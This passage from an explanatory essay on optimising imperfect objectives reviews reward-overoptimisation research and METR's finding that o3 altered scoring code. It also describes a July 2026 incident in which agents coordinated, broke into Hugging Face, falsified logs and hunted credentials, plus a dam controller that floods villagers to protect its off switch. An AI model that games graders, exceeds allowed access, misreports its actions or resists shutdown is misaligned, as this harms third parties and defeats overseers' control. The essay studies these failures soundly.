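Each step down the table multiplies the possible harm by ten and adds less to the score than the step before. For routine work this favours a fairly large q. But if only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser is unlikely to find it unless q is about one in a billion. The limit on harm is then a billion times the ordinary level, which is too high to offer much protection. Quantilisers therefore suit tasks that skilled people already do well, but developers want superhuman systems partly for tasks that skilled people can't yet do well.

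The guarantee also weakens with repetition. A quantiliser that runs a 1 per cent risk of disaster at each of 100 independent decisions has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. Splitting a plan into steps can be worse. If a system picks from the top half of its options (q = 0.5) at each of 20 steps, it can make a particular sequence of steps about a million times as likely as it would ordinarily be. Designers can avoid this by applying the rule once to the whole plan, but then they need to know how common each complete plan is.

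They also have to decide what counts as ordinary. An action that is harmless when one clerk takes it might do great harm when a million copies of a program take it on the same afternoon. Estimates of ordinary harm based on records of clerks' past actions would then be too low, and so would the limit calculated from them.

### A machine unsure of its objective

Stuart Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* leaves the search unchanged but makes the machine initially uncertain about its goal. The machine's purpose is to satisfy people's preferences, which it learns about by observing what they do. Mitchell describes the main technique, inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine infers people's goals from their behaviour instead of being given an objective to maximise.

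Uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people stop it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common answer that AI researchers give to worries about superintelligence. A paperclip maximiser with a long enough horizon would disable the switch. Suppose, however, that a machine of Russell's kind is considering a new production plan. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to its owners and a 20 per cent chance that it would cost them 20. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the owners switch it off if they object. If the owners always judge correctly, the three choices are worth

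go ahead: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

switch off: 0

propose and wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The machine does best by waiting for its owners to decide, because they have information it lacks about which plans they would hate. It has no reason to disable the switch, since they can use it to stop those plans.

This reason weakens as the machine grows more confident. Suppose it becomes 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, and the owners judge wrongly one time in ten. Going ahead is now worth 9.7 and waiting 8.89, so the machine overrules them. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but the problem of the incomplete objective returns if the preferences it considers leave out something people care about. It may then grow confident in the wrong answer and treat their objections as mistakes.

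Learning preferences from behaviour is hard. Researchers have taught robots to do backflips by having people choose the best of several attempts, and the writer Brian Christian thinks similar methods might extend to ideas like kindness. Mitchell doubts it, because kindness depends far more on context, and even truthfulness sometimes has to give way to privacy or tact. People also act against their own values, change them over time and disagree with one another. Maier and colleagues add that even one person's choices are rarely consistent enough to fit a single utility function, so there may be no exact target for the machine to learn. A machine that waits for approval is also slower than one that acts on its own, so its owners may be tempted to tell it to stop asking.

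### A limit on training

Maier and colleagues suggest limiting how far optimisation can go during training, either by stopping early to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent. The limit would apply to general-purpose systems, which developers train to satisfy human preferences across a very wide range of tasks.

Maier and colleagues begin with an argument close to Turner's. They reject what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. A finite network can't represent the ideal behaviour exactly, its training data covers only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best settings. Turner treats the gap between reward and what a system learns as a reason to doubt that training produces reward maximisers, while Maier and colleagues treat it as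 a further source of error, on top of any mistake in the objective. These positions are compatible, since a system can fall well short of maximising its objective and still pursue it far enough to do harm.

Early stopping deliberately gives up performance, so a developer who trained for longer would probably have a better product to sell. A company that chose the riskier design might later have to defend that choice in court, but only if somebody could show that the limit would have prevented the harm. That would be difficult if, as Maier and colleagues argue, nobody can tell in advance where optimisation turns harmful. Nobody could then say how large a safety margin is either. A limit might needlessly prevent useful medical research, or it might be far too high. Maier and colleagues expect loss of control to be irreversible, so people might discover that a limit was too high only when they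 could no longer lower it.

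## Experiments on optimising an imperfect measure

Maier and colleagues may be right that nobody can predict where more optimisation starts to do harm, but researchers can find the point afterwards. To do so, they set up a case in which they know the true goal, give a system only a proxy for it, and record both scores as optimisation continues. Several groups have done this, and others have tested whether the systems that companies actually train will pursue a high score at the expense of the task.

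The best-known early case happened by accident in 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points. The agent learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. People still cite it as an example of a system that followed its objective literally, and it is a good one. But we can't learn from one agent in one game how far a flawed objective can be optimised before the results get worse.

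### A model in place of human judges

Paying people to judge enough answers to trace the whole curve would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a fixed "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of these choices to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and checked the chatbot's gold score along the way.

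They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks one. For both, they measured how far the chatbot's behaviour had moved from where it started by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The gold score starts at 0, and these formulas fitted what happened next:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

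reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's faults lower it later. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

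The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. The table uses made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers per question (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

Someone using best-of-n with this proxy would lose very little by overshooting the peak, and would run out of money long before losing everything. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Without a penalty for drifting, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d rises at a fairly steady rate for as long as training continues.

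Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a fit to existing data. But 60,000 answers correspond to a d of only about 3.2. Under the formula, the gold score falls without limit beyond that point, and since they did not measure this range, the curve there is not evidence of a catastrophe.

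Better proxies helped. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and training them on more comparisons raised the gold score, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiments covered only two sizes. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model. Its effect was much like that of stopping training early, though the paper notes that this may depend on the training settings.

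They also calculated that if training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, the final score rises by βd log k. The result assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. Still, it agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's finding that people do better if they can keep revising the proxy.

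The main weakness of these experiments is that they treat the gold model's score as the truth. Human judges sometimes prefer answers that only look right, and the experiments leave that problem out. The gap between a proxy and what people want is therefore probably wider in practice than in these experiments.

### When the true score falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this rise and fall occurs outside chatbots. They generated small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each, they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases.

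That percentage counts any fall, however small, and depends on which worlds and rewards were sampled, so it doesn't estimate how often real training goes wrong. The experiments do show that a flawed proxy can often be optimised as far as possible without the outcome ending up worse than it was at an earlier stage.

A clip factory can illustrate how optimising an imperfect measure may help at first and then do harm. The factory has 3,000 minutes of machine time a day. A sound clip takes two minutes and a shoddy one takes one. The owner wants sound clips but counts all clips. Starting from zero, the most direct way to raise the count is to make more of both kinds equally, until the time runs out at 1,000 of each. The count can still rise after that, because giving up one sound clip makes room for two shoddy ones. If optimisation continues, the factory ends up making 3,000 shoddy clips and no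 sound ones.

The count rises throughout, from 0 to 2,000 to 3,000, while the number of sound clips goes from 0 to 1,000 and back to 0. The proxy and the true goal can rise together until production reaches the limit on machine time. After that, raising one requires an exchange that may lower the other. If a shoddy clip were worth more than half as much as a sound one, the exchange would benefit the owner. Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing happens in their worlds, where optimisation reaches a series of such limits and the true reward may start to fall at each one.

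They turned this into a rule for stopping. They treat each reward as a direction and measure how much two rewards disagree by the angle θ between them. In the factory, the angle between counting all clips and counting only sound ones is 45 degrees. Optimisation stops once the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times its initial rate, which is 71 per cent for 45 degrees. When the factory runs out of time, the gain drops to 32 per cent, so the factory stops at 1,000 of each, the best point on its path.

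The rule prevented a fall in every case Karwowski and colleagues tested, but stopping early gave up an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule stops once the reward could fall under any goal within the angle, even though carrying on would have increased the reward under most of those goals. The guarantee also requires an upper limit on the angle. An owner who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15 degrees would set the threshold at 26 per cent and carry on until the sound clips had gone. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. That may work for a narrow task, but Maier and colleagues' objection applies fully to a general-purpose system, because nobody can state its true reward.

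Over-optimisation was also less severe for short-sighted agents. This fits the earlier off-switch calculation, in which a machine that looked only a few days ahead gained nothing from disabling the switch.

### What later experiments changed

Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods still over-optimise. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted them, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. The true score was how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answer to a human one. Correcting for the length of answers didn't cure over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

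The 2022 experiments had also left unclear how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have an answer. They assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Beyond a K of roughly log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, and pushing on risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

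The useful K grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. Even if every comparison were relevant to every question (p = 1), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the useful K only from 7.6 to 14.5, and the ceiling on the gain from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

The experiments tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent and did slightly better when choices were noisy. The predicted formula had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. The results are very strong evidence that extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

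Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a real developer doesn't have. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a model in place of people. They also note that combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers low, can reduce the damage. These remedies make the proxy harder to exploit, but it still differs from the real goal.

### Cheating on tests

Researchers have since found many examples in frontier models outside such controlled settings. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had repeatedly cheated on programming and research tasks. For example, it altered scoring code or found the stored answer and copied it.

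How often o3 cheated varied enormously with the task, so a single figure for how often a model cheats is of little use. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, where it occurred in about three runs in ten. On one of those problems, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program, but those tasks were also harder and METR ran them with different supporting software.

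The true rates were probably higher, because each of METR's detection methods missed some cases. METR looked for suspiciously high scores in some runs and had another model search for cheating in others, then checked the flagged runs by hand. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, they agreed on two cases, but only the model search found another two and only the score check found another one.

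METR points out that the boat agent knew nothing about what the objects in its game represented or how people meant the game to be played. Ignorance doesn't explain o3's cheating. After o3 came up with one cheating plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. People who took the same tests had a cash incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

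This is direct evidence against Pinker's argument, but weaker evidence that o3 wanted a high score. METR's tests gave the model no reward, so its behaviour must reflect a habit or an aim it acquired in training, and the tests don't show which. The model may also have recognised that the high-stakes story was made up. o3 is now an old model, so the rates don't describe current ones.

METR also warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The model would then be optimising another imperfect measure, the monitor's verdict. METR would prefer developers to fix the scoring program when they find a flaw in it.

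Reports from everyday use suggest that the problem also occurs outside tests. A collection published in 2026 contains more than three thousand reported cases of reward hacking, ranging from minor nuisances to losses of thousands of dollars, and the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's servers was more serious still. The collection shows that such failures are widespread, but not how frequent they are, because nobody knows how many tasks went well and people tend to report dramatic failures more than dull ones.

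### Language models asked to keep a balance

None of this cheating looks much like the behaviour of a paperclip maximiser, which would never have enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested for such endless maximising more directly, by giving language models simple tasks over many steps in which maximising was the wrong thing to do. In one task, the models had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. In two others, they had to keep one quantity, or several, near a target, as a body does with its temperature. The last task, like the earlier example of the factory town, involved balancing several goals, each with diminishing returns.

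The models often behaved sensibly for many steps and clearly understood the instructions. Many then ignored the targets, or dropped all but one of the goals and pursued that one without limit. In a LessWrong post about the tests, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta describe this as "defaulting" to unbounded maximisation. They say the models were not simply losing track of the conversation, because the failures took the same few forms.

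This drift challenges the idea that language models are safe because they merely predict text. It also fits poorly with Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become more scattered over longer tasks, although the two groups gave their models very different things to do. The cause of the drift is hard to determine. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also saw models fall into oscillations in which they imitated their own earlier moves. A model that has raised a number several times in a row may raise it again because it is continuing the pattern in its own record. In a system that manages a fishery, such repetition could do as much damage as the pursuit of a goal, but a system that only repeats itself would have no reason to plan around people who tried to stop it.

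The tasks tested whether models could keep a balance, not whether they would seek power to avoid losing. According to *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), researchers have proved or measured power-seeking only in restricted settings, such as idealised agents and small grid worlds, and nobody yet knows whether trained frontier systems treat being shut down as something to avoid.

### Whether models learn to please the grader

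People often confuse reward hacking with **reward-seeking**, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines as working out what would earn a high score and acting on it. The boat agent hacked its reward but was not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it avoids tampering with the tests only because it expects a grader to notice.

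That last model is hard to detect, because it behaves exactly like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took a model and made two copies. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader likes a certain feature and the developers like its opposite. They trained the other on documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same task. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as

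grader gap = how often the feature appears when the grader likes it − how often it appears when the developers like it

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader and −100 for one that always followed the developers. Capable models treat a stated grader preference as a trap, so the researchers didn't state it directly in the prompt. When they tried something similar with GPT-5.5, the model treated it as a test and sided with the user.

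The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. If it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

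The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the experiment mainly shows that it became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, which is a fragile kind of honesty. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, which the researchers attributed to the repeated mention of promises.

Later versions might simply be better at absorbing documents, so the researchers also set the developers, users and a fictional European law against one another in 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style. The gaps between those authorities changed comparatively little during training, while the gaps in favour of the grader tended to grow. The method also gave sensible results for models whose leanings the researchers already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86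 points, against 33 for the original, although the gap changed far less in a reward-hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5.

Turner predicted that ordinary training would not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. These results don't refute that, because finishing the task earned the reward, so the model never had to choose between the two. But they make it harder to argue that models only learn habits and have no concept of a grader. Højmark and colleagues can't say whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their results also come from one training run without safety training, so they don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would have behaved. The researchers do cite signs of grader awareness in newer models, such as Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8, which found it in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes.

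*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was one person's project during a training course, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it makes it unsafe to assume that every model trained by reward will turn out like o3.

### Whether varied training makes it worse

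The two results might differ because the two models were trained differently. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Variety in training may be one such pressure. The online post *Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

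Simple arithmetic shows why it might. Suppose a model gets 10,000 rounds of training, and each kind of task has its own trick that earns a high score. Training strengthens each trick 1,000 times if there are ten kinds of task, but only ten times if there are 1,000 kinds. A general habit of working out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000 rounds in both cases. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is, the more variety it needs, and the boundary between where it wins and where it doesn't is close to a straight line when rarity and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

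If this is right, it is awkward for developers, because more varied data, the remedy for the sorting machine that judged clips by their rounded ends, could also favour a model that attends to whoever is scoring the clips rather than to the clips themselves. But doing what the user wants is a general strategy too, and varied training should strengthen it just as much wherever the grader rewards it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only on tasks where the grader rewards something else. The effect of variety would then depend on how many of the graders reward the wrong thing, which neither the o3 nor the Olmo experiment varied.

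## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days trying to satisfy a grader, and in the process broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In the hacking test, ExploitGym, each agent (one running copy of a model) gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI uses such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so it ran the agents without many of the safeguards in its public products. It relied on a closed environment with no internet access to contain them.

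The day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer* (Miessler, 2026) called the incident an actual instance of the thought experiment. Others thought talk of runaway AI distracted from OpenAI's mistakes. Both sides at first relied on short announcements. Hugging Face published a detailed technical account on 29 July, but OpenAI did not publish its full report until late August.

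### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training that were meant to work alone began leaving one another messages on a shared internal server. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July new agents had set up another message board.

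OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days on its premises to study what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the board up to 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so most agents never took part. But of the 533 on the board while the attack was growing, more than nine in ten joined. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

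The agents reached the internet, entered Hugging Face's systems and took some private data. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was behind it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

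### A check that did not exist

ExploitGym has 898 problems, and before the incident no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Many of the unsolved problems may have no solution. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the flaw the problem specifies.

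Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any problem without solving it. They could have submitted these flags for full marks. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym, which mentions a further check on whether the agent used the intended flaw, and concluded that the grader would reject the flags. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the days the agents then spent trying to pass it could not have raised their scores.

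The agents already had the answers when they chose Hugging Face, which also changes the usual account of why they chose it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), the security researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer compares them to a pupil who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in how the grader worked. Of the 100, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted access or credentials that the group could use. These counts are rough because an AI system did the sorting and the investigators had little time to check it.

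### What the agents wrote about it

OpenAI published extracts from the agents' written reasoning. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", then added "Yet goal solution" and continued. Another, quoted by Wijk and colleagues, acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing it. A few agents refused. One called the hacking "clearly unethical", and another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because that would be manipulating a real person. These objections seldom changed what an agent did. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

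Training probably explains part of the incident. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found a growing amount of elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files and testing the limits of the tools provided. The training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the incident, which is fair because nobody has trained the same model without reinforcing the cheating to compare the results.

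It's harder to say how dishonest the agents were. They worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain some false output. Yet *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary of the investigation, reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to fool an automated grader, and the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent gave a harmless-sounding description to malicious code it submitted to Hugging Face.

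This finding is reassuring but not very certain. The investigators couldn't read millions of words themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. A falsified record would also mislead a person who relied on it, whoever the agent meant it for.

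### A misaligned goal or a badly run test

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the case "textbook-perfect". He argues that chatbots that imitate helpful people had made the paperclip maximiser look out of date, but that companies then began training models to succeed at long tasks such as coding and hacking, which gave them goals based on success. He answers the objection that the AI was only doing what OpenAI told it to do by saying that the paperclip maximiser was also only doing what it was told.

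In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, says that people designed a test that measured success by results, deliberately relaxed the controls and underestimated the models. Buckley says that if you ask a dog to fetch a ball and leave the garden gate open, it may fetch one from the park, and nobody would say it had gone rogue. The social scientist Hannes Cools told The Philadelphia Inquirer that switching off safeguards "is a human decision" and that the AI followed its instructions. Cal Newport concludes that OpenAI has become reckless.

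OpenAI's own figures support much of this criticism. When it later repeated the test with the standard instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't running them on the original test. It believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

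Unlike a dog going through an open gate, the agents had to find previously unknown flaws to get out, and they wrote down that their destination was probably off limits before going there. They also didn't simply follow instructions, as Alexander mistakenly suggested in his first post. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI told the agents in the prompt to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail, though Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt. In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander says that the models disobeyed what OpenAI told them but did what their training had given them an incentive to do. That seems a better description, and it brings the case closer to Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story than to Bostrom's.

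The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts most of Buckley's facts but objects to the comfort people take from them. A paperclip maximiser also keeps the goal it was given, so if the agents "didn't go rogue", neither would a maximiser that was killing everybody. The two readings are compatible, because the agents' training helps explain why they needed to be stopped and OpenAI's lapses explain why nobody stopped them. How a court would weigh the two is a separate question.

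Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies risks from AI, gave a narrower reading in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026). He described the incident as reward hacking: the models pursued their goal in the cleverest way they could find and never departed from it. He saw no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. The August evidence mostly supports him on scheming against people, but it fits less well with his claim that the models kept to their goal. Some agents stopped working on their own problems and gathered access for the group instead, and one of them wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task.

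The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Alexander quotes, warned early on against treating the incident as proof that current methods of making models safe don't work. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied those methods to every model involved. This may well be true of the research model, but it can't be the whole explanation, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had prepared for the public, also took part in the attack.

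Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that an over-literal system would fail early, in a setting where little was at stake, and that its owners would shut it down. That is roughly what happened, since the model failed before release and OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that it had deactivated the model. But Narayanan and Kapoor treated testing as the safe stage. In this case, the damage to another company occurred during testing, and the people running the test didn't notice for a week.

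### Anthropic's three cases

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after reading about OpenAI's incident, and found the intrusions in six. Two of the organisations confirmed that they had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

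Buckley's open gate fits these cases much better. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the test environment. While looking for the hidden flag, the models came across real computers and mistook them for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says no model pursued a goal of its own.

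The three models behaved differently once they had reason to doubt what Anthropic had told them. The newest, an unreleased research model, had already broken into its target when it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, and carried on. Fifteen real computers ran the harmful software it published.

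The oldest model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same company in four runs. It recognised in all four that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. Anthropic explains that the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but also reports that it reasoned this way in only two of the four runs. False beliefs excuse much of what the models did in these tests, but they excuse less when the belief allows the model to finish its task, or when the model no longer holds it.

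### How far the paperclip comparison goes

ExploitGym's score counts flags and has no term for the security of other companies' computers, just as the maximiser's formula has no term for people. The score was also a proxy for how well OpenAI's models could hack, and OpenAI would have learned nothing about that from a high score if the agents had not earned the flags.

The agents sought credentials and access for their own sake, which looks like instrumental convergence. This is more persuasive evidence than results from small artificial worlds, because nobody designed the test to look for it. But the agents were working on hacking problems, where stolen credentials are nearly always useful, so a habit from training could explain the behaviour without any general tendency to seek power.

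A limited goal may not limit the effort an agent puts into it. Bostrom describes a machine that has to make only a fixed number of paperclips but keeps recounting them because it has a tiny doubt about the total. The agents' goal was also limited, since a test, unlike the maximiser's goal, has a top mark. They had the right answers but worked for days to make sure the grader would accept them. The comparison is inexact, because the agents thought rejection was likely and so had more than a tiny doubt to settle.

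The paperclip story has one machine with one permanent goal. OpenAI's incident involved hundreds of short-lived agents, most of them working on different problems, and they often got in each other's way. Some overwrote others' work and ignored requests to pause. This looks more like Hägele and colleagues' hot mess than a single mind carrying out a plan. But the agents' mistakes were mostly in the same direction. Because the agents had been reading one another's messages, this agreement is weaker evidence of a shared goal than if they had worked alone.

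Some agents even volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, and with them their chance of passing, so that others could learn about the grader. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this unless it thought it had no chance of passing, as some did. Bostrom allowed that software might not mind losing one copy if another with the same goal survived, and one agent did hand its notes to a newcomer with the same problem and a larger budget. But this can't explain why agents helped others that were working on different problems. OpenAI suspects that the cooperation came from training that rewarded agents for working together.

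Nothing in the published record shows the agents resisting shutdown. Early on 12 July, a large group of them, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment, apparently because something external ended their runs. They seem to have had no warning, so nobody can tell what they would have done if warned.

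## How a misdirected system differs from a hostile agent

A system can resist shutdown, deceive people and attack them without wanting anyone harmed, so this behaviour doesn't show whether it is hostile or misdirected. That depends on whether harm is a side effect of pursuing its goal, a means to that goal, or the goal itself. If OpenAI's agents had fought to keep running, plenty of people would have called them hostile, but that behaviour alone wouldn't have shown that they were.

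### Three reasons to flood a village

Suppose a computer controls a hydroelectric dam above a village, and one night it floods the village.

The objective of a dam's controller might be to generate as much electricity as possible. The dam produces 80 megawatts at the highest flow the riverbed can carry and 100 megawatts at full flow, which floods a village in the valley. The controller chooses full flow. It would have done the same if the valley had been empty, so the flood is only a side effect.

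In another hypothetical case, the objective is the same, but the dam has smaller turbines that already produce their maximum of 80 megawatts at the safe flow. Releasing more water would not directly generate more electricity. However, the dam's off switch is in the village and the villagers are about to use it, so the controller floods the village to keep them away from it. The flood is then a means of generating more electricity.

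The controller might instead want to drown the villagers. The flood would then be its **end**, and it would give up electricity to cause one. Only this controller is a hostile agent. The side-effect controller and the self-protecting controller are both misdirected systems with the same objective.

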